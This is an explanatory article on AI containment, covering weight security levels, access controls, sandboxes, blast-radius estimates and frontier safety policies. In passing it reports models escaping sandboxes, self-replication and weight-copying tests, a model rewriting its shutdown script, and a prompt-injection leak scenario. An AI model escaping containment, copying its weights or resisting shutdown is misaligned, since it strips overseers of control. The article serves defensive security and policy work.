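# Inbound and Outbound Containment of AI Systems: Who Can Reach the Weights and What the Model Can Reach

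## The two directions of containment

AI containment means limiting who can reach an AI model and what the model can reach. These two jobs often fall to different people. Security staff keep thieves, rivals and unauthorised employees away from the files that make up the model. Product engineers decide which documents, networks and machines the model may access while it works. Both groups call their work containment, but a developer can do one job well and the other badly.

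### Weights, interfaces and agents

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful output. RAND, an American research organisation, describes them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The weights are stored in files, which anyone with access can copy. Whoever holds a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's knowledge, and can train it further, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests. According to RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for organisations that run AI systems, stolen or altered weights can lead to replicas of the model, degraded performance or targeted attacks.

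Most users of a commercial model have no access to its weights. They send text through an interface, such as a chat page or an API (a connection through which one program calls another). The developer's servers run the model and send back only its reply. This lets the developer turn customers away, filter requests, keep records and switch the service off, none of which it can do with a stolen copy.

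A model by itself only takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software connects it to tools, which are functions it can call to run code, read a file or send a message. The model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next command, often for hundreds of steps. Some tools control actuators, which are anything that lets a model's output change the world, from a payment service to a robot arm. Many tools also need a credential, such as a password, key or token, that proves to another system what its holder may do.

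Developers usually run an agent's code in a sandbox, a restricted environment cut off from the surrounding system. The sandbox may be a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which a program called a hypervisor separates from the physical host. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published after the company's models broke out of a test environment, describes one such set-up, in which each agent had a computer with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately. It intended some tasks to run with no internet access, while others needed limited browsing or package downloads. An agent's capabilities therefore depend on its tools and its network settings, and a reviewer has to check both.

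### Who is under restraint

Inbound containment limits which people, accounts and organisations can reach a model or its weights. Outbound containment limits what a running model can read, change or trigger outside itself.

Inbound containment limits who can reach the weights, and outbound containment limits what the model can reach, regardless of which way data flows. A thief who downloads a set of weights breaches inbound containment, even though the data leaves the developer's network. Security engineers call this exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data from a protected environment. An agent that opens a forbidden web page pulls data in, but it breaks a rule of outbound containment. Network engineers, however, use "inbound" and "outbound" for the direction of traffic. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, for instance, recommends blocking suspicious inbound and outbound traffic,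 meaning data that enters or leaves a network. They call traffic that leaves a protected environment egress, and controls on egress serve both kinds of containment.

"Inbound containment" and "outbound containment" are descriptive labels, not established standard terms. Company policies and technical papers mostly use "containment" without specifying which kind.

| | Inbound containment | Outbound containment |
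|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Outside attackers, dishonest or coerced staff, anyone holding a stolen credential | The model, whether through its own error or misaligned goals, or because a user or attacker has steered it |
| Thing protected | The weights, and control over who may run or alter the model | Everything outside the model: files, credentials, networks, other people's systems, machinery |
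| Typical boundary | Access controls on staff and accounts; a weight enclave | A sandbox or virtual machine; controls on egress |
| Sign of failure | Unusual access or a large transfer; sometimes nothing, since the original files stay in place | A forbidden connection or action; sometimes only a normal-looking log entry |
| Reversibility | Very low once a copy is out | Varies: an operator can revoke a credential or restore a file, but cannot take back disclosed data |

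The adversaries on the inbound side range from opportunistic criminals to the intelligence services of large states, and RAND grades this range on a scale of security levels from SL1 to SL5. Three defences recur in this work. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as needed. Two-party authorisation requires two people to approve a sensitive action, so that one bribed or deceived employee is not enough. A weight enclave is a small, heavily protected zone where a developer holds and uses the unencrypted weights. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires every system that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights to operate inside such an enclave and to run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed.

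On the outbound side, a model can cause harm without being hostile. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) sorts the risks by origin. A user may direct the agent to do damage, through malice or carelessness. The model may take a harmful step that nobody asked for; Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. An outside attacker may also take over the agent, for example by prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. A boundary in the environment works against all three risks. If a credential never enters the sandbox, the agent cannot leak it, whatever prompted the attempt. Engineers measure such a boundary by the blast radius it leaves, which is the most damage that could follow if an agent or account misbehaved or fell under someone else's control. An allowlist, which permits only listed destinations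 or actions, is a common way to shrink the blast radius.

Both kinds of failure can go unnoticed. Copying the weights leaves the original file unchanged. Anthropic points out that when an agent sends data out through a permitted connection, the record shows only a successful, authorised call. The two failures differ most in what an operator can do next. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes preventing the use of powerful weights as very challenging once malicious actors or the public have them. The operator of a misbehaving agent can at least stop it and cut off its access, though how much harm remains depends on which actuators it had already used.

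Developers of open-weight models publish the weights deliberately, so the published version has no inbound boundary to defend. Outbound containment is still necessary, because anyone who runs a copy as an agent has to decide what that copy may access.

### One word in two kinds of document

The meaning of "containment" varies widely even within Anthropic's documents. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) distinguished deployment risks, which come from active use of a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. Its examples of containment risk were a malicious actor stealing a dangerous model and a model escaping by itself during internal use, so the definition covered both directions. The protective measures, however, mostly addressed theft. The policy's summary table labeled them as the measures required to store model weights, and the main requirement for the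 third safety level was security strong enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and states could not do so without significant expense.

By the time of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had renamed the pair "Deployment Standards" and "Security Standards". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the risks more clearly. It covers theft of weights under the thresholds for weapons and automated research, and it gives misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings their own threshold, where the likely measures include restricting the models and monitoring their behaviour. In the same year, Anthropic's engineers used "containment" for sandboxes, virtual machines and egress controls, which is the outbound sense and nearly the reverse of the term's meaning in the 2023 table.

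Writers on risk management have mostly kept the older usage. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) describes containment measures as largely information security measures that control access to the model, although where loss of control is a concern it also includes "containing an agentic AI model". Its examples, such as extreme isolation of weight storage and insider threat programmes, all come from RAND's work on weight theft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies using a similar definition, information security that prevents theft or self-exfiltration. It also found that measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped across the industry, with companies tending to describe open research directions instead. A company that commits to "containment"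 in its framework may therefore be promising a good deal of protection for the weights but very little restriction on an agent's network access. The same gap exists in research. *Guillotine* (2025), a proposed design for isolating malicious models, contrasts RAND's focus on weight theft with the more general problem of sandboxing a malicious AI.

Containment is also a term in incident response, where it means stopping a breach from spreading. The "initial containment measures" that OpenAI describes taking in July 2026 were emergency steps after a failure, not the boundary that failed.

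### From confinement to containment

The outbound problem is older than modern AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs a program, or "service", written by someone else. Existing protections could stop the service from reading data the customer had not granted it, but not from passing on data it had legitimately received. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally gives the customer no sign that it has happened.

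Lampson then listed ways a service could leak its customer's data. It could write to a file that its owner would read later. It could encode information in its bill, which the owner must receive. It could also vary its load on the computer to signal to another program that measured the changes in speed. He called channels of this last kind, which were not intended for communication, covert channels. Total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, would close every path, but he judged it impractical. He proposed instead that any untrusted program called by a confined one must also be confined, and that the customer should determine what the service can put into the remaining channels. Where full enforcement was too burdensome, he suggested accepting some leakage and capping its rate.

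Lampson also saw the inbound problem. The service might be proprietary or hold private data, so it needed protection from its customer. He called such matters interesting but set them aside. If the service is a model and the private data are its weights, his three-page paper already identifies both directions of containment.

Work on confining AI in particular began with a more extreme adversary, a superintelligent system. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defined an "AI confinement problem" in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked how people might keep such a system from leaking out of a closed environment. Its answers included a communication protocol meant to exclude hidden messages and a class of safe questions to ask the machine. Others called the idea "AI boxing". The early proposals collected in *AI Boxing (Containment)* (Bloom and Multicore) include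 physically isolating the system, giving it no control over any machinery, and periodically resetting its memory.

The human operator seemed to be the weak point. In a role-playing game called the AI-box experiment, one person played the AI and tried over text chat to persuade another to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI five times and Justin Corwin 26 times, and they won many of the games but not all. Yudkowsky never published his transcripts, and players in a game risk little by giving in, so the results are weak evidence of how real staff would behave. They do show that when a person can release the AI, containment depends on that person resisting persuasion.

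Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, brought the subject closer to ordinary computer security. Expanding on their shorter paper *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), they defined containment as the barriers that stop an unsafe AI from falsifying its tests, taking more resources or hacking its way onto the internet. They saw it as a tool for testing systems safely while researchers worked on better-behaved ones, and did not think it would serve in the long term. They also sorted measures by cost:

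- Light containment covers cheap and convenient technology, such as virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes.
- Medium containment adds modest costs, for example through specialised hardware or redundant real-time supervision.
- Heavy containment is meant to hold even a superintelligence, for example by restricting output to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order.

By this classification, the sandboxes and virtual machines around commercial agents in 2026 count as light containment. Babcock and colleagues doubted that light measures would suffice for a superintelligent system. They found that critical flaws had been discovered within the previous two years in every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they examined, and they expected many more to be found. A sufficiently capable model could look for flaws unknown to those who could fix them (zero-days). Disconnecting the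 machine from all networks would not be enough either, since a model could still tamper with its tests, its monitors or its hardware. They also thought researchers would control everything a contained AI learned from, but current models train on vast amounts of public text and many agents browse the web. They mentioned the inbound direction only once, saying that a laboratory with a working prototype would probably attract espionage.

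Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that fundamental limits on computation make total containment of a superintelligence impossible in principle. This would rule out a guarantee of total containment, but an operator can often achieve the much weaker goal of limiting the damage from a particular agent with particular tools.

### A model that copies its own weights

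A model that copies its own weights out of a service breaches both outbound and inbound containment. In a well-separated service, an agent's tools run in a sandbox while the weights sit on other servers, so the model has no direct route to its own files. It would first have to leave the sandbox, which defeats outbound containment. It would then have to obtain a credential that the weight store accepts and read the files, which defeats inbound containment, and get them past the egress controls. The result would be as hard to reverse as any other theft of weights.

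The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers four abilities necessary for a model to replicate itself in the wild: obtaining its own weights, installing a copy on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping hold of those machines while evading human control. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models for the institute with a set of evaluations called RepliBench. They found no credible threat of self-replication at that time, but the models succeeded on many component tasks and were improving fast. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) reported that open-weight Qwen models had copied their own weights to other machines in tests, and that closed models had also copied Qwen's weights, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeding in 81% of attempts. The models could already reach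 Qwen's weights, which are public, so these tests don't show whether a closed model could get its own weights out of a guarded store.

Developers have begun to plan for the two failures together. After the July 2026 break-out, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) listed measures including more isolated sandboxes, less internet access and further controls on access to model weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might exfiltrate itself as a distinct form of insider threat, and they expect most of the defences to overlap with those against hostile states. Their draft includes a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave, which slows a transfer equally whether a spy or a model attempts it. The draft does not yet contain measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, but they expect to address such models in later revisions.

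## Deciding how much containment a model needs

An organisation setting up containment has to decide how capable a thief its weight security must withstand. That depends mainly on the model's abilities, which determine what a stolen copy is worth and to whom. The organisation also has to estimate how much damage the running model could do before anyone stopped it, which depends more on what the organisation has connected the model to than on its abilities.

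### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) sorted attacks into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the attackers' resources and capabilities. It defined a security level for each class as the protection a system needs to withstand attacks in that class. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below.

| Level | What it should withstand | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
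| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals (OC2) | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups doing untargeted or low-priority work |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
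| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The world's most capable states, on their few most important targets |

The OC classes grade operations, so the same state can run attacks in more than one class. The top cyber powers can run OC4 attacks more than 100 times a year, but they run OC5 attacks against only a handful of targets. A developer choosing between SL4 and SL5 therefore has to judge how high its model would rank among a foreign government's priorities.

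To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and military takeover. The experts scored the feasibility of each attack for each class of attacker from 1 (low) to 5 (high), usually assuming the target was an average technology company with basic protection. RAND placed a defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the matching attack. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has only defended itself against criminals may therefore have no plan for these eight.

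These scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but agreed less about the higher levels. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND therefore defined a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers, and a system at SL5 as one that could only plausibly be claimed to do so. RAND considered SL5 unattainable at the time.

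A security level does little good unless every copy of the weights meets it. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public API and installations run by other organisations. If the main store meets SL4 and a copy on a research cluster meets only SL2, a thief will target the copy on the cluster. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company that worries about its own staff needs at least SL3.

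A developer's secrets include the ideas behind a model as well as its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the scale to these ideas, defining five parallel levels and listing 44 ways an insight could be stolen. An insight can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so a developer cannot lock it in one place like a file.

### Which models need which level

RAND deliberately left open which models need which security level. Developers decide this in their safety frameworks, mostly through capability thresholds. A threshold is an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published frameworks and found such thresholds in nine and commitments on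 weight security in eleven.

Anthropic's policy is the most explicitly tied to RAND's scale. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, sets four thresholds and separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it plans to do itself. The company's own plans refer to "ASL-3" protections, which it developed for the third of its earlier AI Safety Levels.

| Threshold | Recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
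|---|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft; limits on misuse | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections |
| The model can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Security roughly at SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider set of uses |
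| A misaligned system in a high-stakes setting could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Compartments, restrictions, code review and monitoring; evidence about the model's abilities and tendencies | Report on abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk |
| The model can replace the company's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automated research | Security roughly at SL4; controls that bind every insider, including the chief executive | Research into much stronger security; central logs of all critical AI development |

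Anthropic recommends SL4 for two of these thresholds but does not promise to reach it. Its ASL-3 security standard is lower, and Anthropic amended it in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). ASL-3 therefore does not fully meet even RAND's SL3, which includes insider threats.

Anthropic's reason for the split is that one developer cannot make the whole industry safe. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For weight security, this argument is stronger when competitors are close. A thief who can take an equally capable model from a careless rival gains little from attacking a careful company. When one company is clearly ahead, no other weights offer the same abilities, so whether anyone can steal them depends on that company's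 security. Anthropic's policy makes an exception for this case. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, uses two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and it needs safeguards before release and suitable security controls during development. A model that reaches "Critical" could create a new kind of threat, and it needs safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Security has to come before release because a thief can copy the weights as soon as training produces them.

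In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which METR quotes, Google DeepMind identifies the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm and defines each "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one. The framework has separate levels for misuse, automated machine-learning research and misalignment. For example, the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies to a model that helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

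A threshold is useful only if the protection is ready when a model reaches it. Some of RAND's higher-level measures could take years to put in place, far longer than a training run, so a developer has to choose the level for its next model while working on the current one. If security falls behind, the developer can wait or go ahead with less protection. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing in that case, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The present version mostly leaves the decision to judgement. Late in 2026, Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted chief executive Dario Amodei as willing to wait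 longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

An organisation without its own framework can reason the same way by asking what harm a copy of the model would make possible, which attackers could use a copy to cause that harm, and which of RAND's classes those attackers belong to. If a model would mainly help a terrorist group, for instance, its weights need SL3, because RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3. For inbound containment, an organisation that only rents a model through an API just has to protect the accounts and keys that give access to the service.

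### Estimating the blast radius

RAND's scale covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, so outbound containment needs a different measure. That measure must account for a model's access as well as its abilities, since the same model can be nearly harmless in a chat window and dangerous with a company's passwords. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, for example, applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, as well as some capacity for acting on their own and for deception. An operator can therefore bring a system below the threshold by removing access, without changing the model.

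A blast-radius estimate begins with an inventory of the agent's tools, the data it can read and the credentials it can use. Credentials are the easiest to underestimate. An agent may need a key only to read one folder, but if the key also allows deletion across the whole drive, the inventory should include deletion. An agent that can edit a company's deployment scripts can make them run commands with the deployment system's credentials, so the inventory should also include everything those credentials allow. The reviewer has to keep tracing permissions that lead to other permissions until there are no new ones to add.

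The next step is to find the worst combination of tools. For example, if an office assistant can read its user's email, open web pages and send messages, a stranger can publish a web page with hidden instructions that cause the assistant to collect private emails and send them to the stranger. A review that approved the tools one at a time would miss this risk, because each tool looks reasonable by itself.

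Checking every combination of tools soon becomes impractical, since ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. For data leaks, a reviewer can instead list the sensitive stores the agent can read and the routes by which it can send anything out, then pair them. Four stores and three routes make twelve possible leaks. Closing one route removes four of these and removing one store removes three, so in this case it is better to start with the routes. Destructive actions need a similar list that notes how long each would take to undo and whether anyone would notice. A deleted file with a backup may take an hour to restore, but a subtle flaw in a widely used program could stay hidden for months.

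The estimate should also cover what happens if the sandbox fails. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, so an estimate based on the environment's intended network settings would have been too low. A reviewer can make one estimate that assumes the sandbox holds and another that assumes the agent has escaped onto the host machine. If the second estimate is unacceptably high, the host holds something that should be kept elsewhere, such as an administrator's password.

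Blast radius leaves out probability, which also matters when deciding whether to deploy an agent. Almost any useful agent could do serious damage in the worst case, so an organisation that looked only at blast radius might never deploy one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm. But it also lists ways the first two arguments could fail. The models might have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. A limit on access still works if those judgements are wrong, provided the model cannot break it. Blast radius is most useful for comparing two configurations of the same agent and for finding permissions that add much danger and little value.

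### Why neither direction replaces the other

A developer with a limited budget cannot use strong containment in one direction to make up for weak containment in the other. Theft is the clearest example, because none of the developer's filters, sandboxes or logs apply to a stolen copy, and the thief can connect it to any tools they like. RAND found that a thief with the weights would need only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but RAND estimated that running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

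An agent running on stolen weights has none of the credentials that the developer or its customers gave the original, so it cannot open their files without breaking in. At first it can reach only what the thief controls, and how much further it gets depends on the model's skill at breaking into other systems. Theft of a model with weak hacking skills may therefore do less immediate damage than a badly configured agent inside a company, but that difference soon disappears if the model is good at hacking.

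Guarding the weights does not stop a model from misusing access that its operator has given it. An agent with a payment credential can send money to the wrong person even if its weights are secure. Restricting the service to trusted users prevents some deliberate misuse, but trusted users still make mistakes and ask their agents to open documents that strangers wrote.

A model can need different levels of inbound and outbound containment, but extra containment in one direction does not make up for too little in the other. The strongest case for a trade-off is a model whose abilities are widely available. A thief would gain little from its weights, so heavy spending on weight security makes no sense. Its outbound limits still need just as much care, because even a mediocre model can delete a database if it has an administrator's password.

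Inbound and outbound containment overlap when an agent works close to the weights. For weight security, an agent that can log in to the developer's internal network is another insider. If the weights need SL3, the agent's permissions have to meet SL3's standard for employees, including restricted interfaces to the weights and monitoring of sensitive access. Otherwise an attacker could take over the agent by prompt injection and use it to reach files that no outsider could reach directly.

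### When anyone can download the weights

Open-weight models are the extreme case, since the developer's only inbound decision is whether to publish the weights. A leak can put a closed model in the same position. RAND knew of one clear example of such a leak, and perhaps a second, each involving a model that was among the strongest at the time. After either a release or a leak, whoever runs a copy sets the outbound limits, so a hospital may set strict ones while a criminal sets none.

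The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes its weights for anyone to download, argues that openness speeds up academic research and economic innovation, lets outsiders inspect how the models behave, and strengthens society's defences. Organisations can also run an open model on their own machines, so confidential data need never reach the developer. Closed models are hard to inspect as thoroughly, since outsiders using an API see only what its owner permits. The benefit for defence is less certain, because it depends on defenders putting a new model to use faster than attackers do, and the developer cannot withdraw the model if defenders are slower.

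DeepSeek published a policy on these risks on 3 December 2026. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with models that already exist:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer them online and publish the weights once they pass the applicable safety tests.
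- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the best models available only through controlled services. They need further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval.
- L3 models match or exceed those leading models. DeepSeek will publish the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

An internal ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights at L2 and above. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the same three tiers.

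Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense because a weaker model adds little to what attackers can do if they can already download a stronger one. But the ceiling for L1 rises whenever any developer publishes a stronger open model, so a model that would have needed committee approval in January may not need it in June. The safety tests and red lines therefore have to set a fixed limit.

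DeepSeek's policy also requires separate approvals for releasing a model as an online service and as a download. The download does not include the safeguards on DeepSeek's servers, so, as Liu reports, the company tests every model intended for open release without them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. Anyone who runs the downloaded version should plan for the higher figure. Storing the shutdown script where the agent has no write permission also protects it, however often the model tries to change it. Even a test without safeguards may understate what a hostile user could do, because that user can first retrain the model to remove its refusals.

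### Three systems compared

Suppose one company runs a chat assistant, a coding agent and an internal research agent. The assistant and the coding agent use the same released model, which could significantly help a novice make a known biological weapon. The research agent uses a newer, unreleased model that can do most of the work of the company's research staff and has crossed the threshold for automated research. The outbound grades below range from low to severe and apply only to this example.

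| | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Internal research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text replies and a library of public documents; no credentials | A customer's code, a sandbox, package downloads, a key for submitting changes | The company's research code, experiment results, training jobs and safety tests |
| Worst combination | A wrong or harmful answer that a person acts on | Hidden instructions in a package make it leak passwords or plant a flaw in the code | It alters the training of a later model and the tests meant to reveal the change |
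| Inbound level | SL3 | SL3 | SL4 |
| Outbound grade | Low | High | Severe |

The chat assistant and the coding agent share the same weights, so they need the same inbound level. SL3 is the right starting point because the people most likely to misuse such a model include well-resourced terrorist organisations. SL2 would not protect against those organisations or the company's own staff, although Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft at this threshold, which could support a lower level than SL3.

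Their outbound grades differ because the company has connected them to different things. The assistant can affect the world only through the person who reads its reply. That person could still misuse a dangerous answer, so the company needs to limit what the assistant will explain, but removing tools wouldn't reduce that risk. The coding agent reads text from strangers, holds a useful key and has a route to the internet. Its grade would drop if the company kept passwords out of the code, limited downloads to approved packages and had a person review every change.

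The research agent scores highest in both directions. Its weights need roughly SL4 under Anthropic's industry recommendation, since a hostile state could use them to speed up its own AI research. Its outbound grade is severe because its mistakes or sabotage could carry over into later models. Anthropic expects the risk from misaligned systems to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence both how the company trains its successors and the evidence it uses to judge their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* considers catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models unlikely compared with harm from internal use. The research agent also reads the company's unpublished methods, so a single leak could reveal insights that weight security does not protect.

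A small change to a product can raise or lower one score without affecting the other. If the company gives the chat assistant access to users' email and lets it send messages, its outbound grade rises from low to high, but its weights still need SL3. If the company replaces the coding agent's model with a downloaded open-weight one, that product no longer has secret weights to protect, but the agent can still leak the customer's passwords. If the company withdraws the research agent's permission to change safety tests and requires a person to approve each training job, the agent's outbound grade falls, but its weights still need SL4.

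## Limiting which people and accounts can reach the weights

Once an organisation has chosen a security level, it can begin with the digital side of inbound containment, which covers the files, accounts and programs through which someone could read the weights. It makes sense to count the copies of the weights first, because the organisation can't restrict access to a copy it has forgotten.

### Counting the copies

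A developer usually holds many sets of weights for each model. During training, the software regularly saves a snapshot of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not waste weeks of computing. Engineers later make fine-tuned variants, compressed versions that cost less to run, backups, and a copy for each group of servers that handles customer requests. Cloud companies that sell the model on their own platforms may hold more copies.

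A 90-day training run that saves a checkpoint every six hours produces 360 of them, and the late ones may be nearly as capable as the finished model. If the developer keeps only one per week, about 13 remain. But if an automatic backup copied each checkpoint before the developer deleted it, all 360 still exist.

At SL2, RAND expects a developer to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, and either to block unauthorised copies or to search the network for them regularly. At SL3, the weights sit in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make extra copies for convenience. Compressed and partial copies also count as copies of the weights. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight. In a mixture-of-experts model, which is divided into partly separate subnetworks, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

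A useful inventory lists where each copy of the weights is, which accounts can read it, which key decrypts it and when someone will delete it. The developer also needs to search automatically for unusually large files, since staff may forget to report a copy or may misconfigure the storage that holds it. RAND cites a case of misconfigured storage in which Microsoft AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. The developer can make all old encrypted copies unreadable by destroying their key, provided nobody has a copy of it.

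Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, insider threat protections, audit logs and approval for model deployments. RAND's SL3 is stricter in one respect, as it allows no third-party service to access the weights. A cloud company can still supply the machines, but the developer must not share them with other customers.

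### Fewer people and narrower interfaces

Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore includes several kinds of access and a limit on how many people have the more powerful ones.

| Kind of access | Who might need it | RAND's limit at SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Send text, receive text | Customers and most employees | No fixed number |
| Fine-tune through a restricted interface | Researchers who adapt the model | Trusted researchers only |
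| Run any code, with a cap on the data that comes out | Researchers with unusual experiments | 100 people |
| Run any code on an isolated network | Researchers who study the model's internals | 50 people |
| Copy the full weights | Staff who set up new data centres | 20 people |

The restricted fine-tuning interface has two functions. One sends data forward through the model and returns the result from its last layer. The other sends the error signal backward so the system can adjust the weights. The researcher chooses the training data but never receives the weights.

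Security staff have to check what such functions could reveal when called repeatedly, because a short program can extract every weight in the model even through a function that returns only one at a time. RAND also warns against letting researchers define any loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors) they like, because an engineer could design one that reveals the weights. Many existing tools for debugging and interpretability research give full access to the weights, so they do not fit any of RAND's approved interfaces.

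The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Narrow interfaces ease this conflict because researchers can do most of the same work without direct access.

### Two-party authorisation and logs

Under Anthropic's two-party system, an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person must approve the request at that moment. The permission expires automatically. RAND's SL3 requires several people, including a senior figure such as the chief information security officer, to approve each instance of copying the full weights and to fix the number of copies in advance.

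Two-party authorisation works much better with a small group. Suppose each authorised account independently has a 1% chance of being taken over by an attacker in a given year, and any two accounts can together approve a request.

| Authorised accounts | Chance that an attacker controls at least one | Chance that an attacker controls at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

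If each account independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, requiring a second approval cuts the risk by a factor of more than ten with 20 accounts, but by little more than half with 100. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and real accounts are not independent, since one flaw in a shared login system could expose all of them. A company can lower the risk further by letting only a few designated people give the second approval. They need time to read each request, or they will approve everything out of habit.

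The two-party rule also has to cover the software that guards the weights, because an engineer who can change that software on their own can remove the rule. RAND requires at least two people to approve such changes, with no emergency command that skips the review. At SL4, it adds a delay of, for example, 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight.

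Logs should record who asked for access, who approved it, which copy they used and what they did. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, these records go into a system that accepts new entries but no edits. At SL4, hardware enforces this restriction, for instance by sending the records to a separate network over a one-way link. Logs also have to cover everyone who could misuse the weights. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

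### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption makes a stolen file useless to anyone without the key. In its baseline controls for models in operation, RAND recommends encrypting data at rest, in transit and in use. Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, and encryption in transit protects them as they move between machines. Neither protects the weights while the model is running, because the processor needs them decrypted, and someone who controls the machine could read them from its memory.

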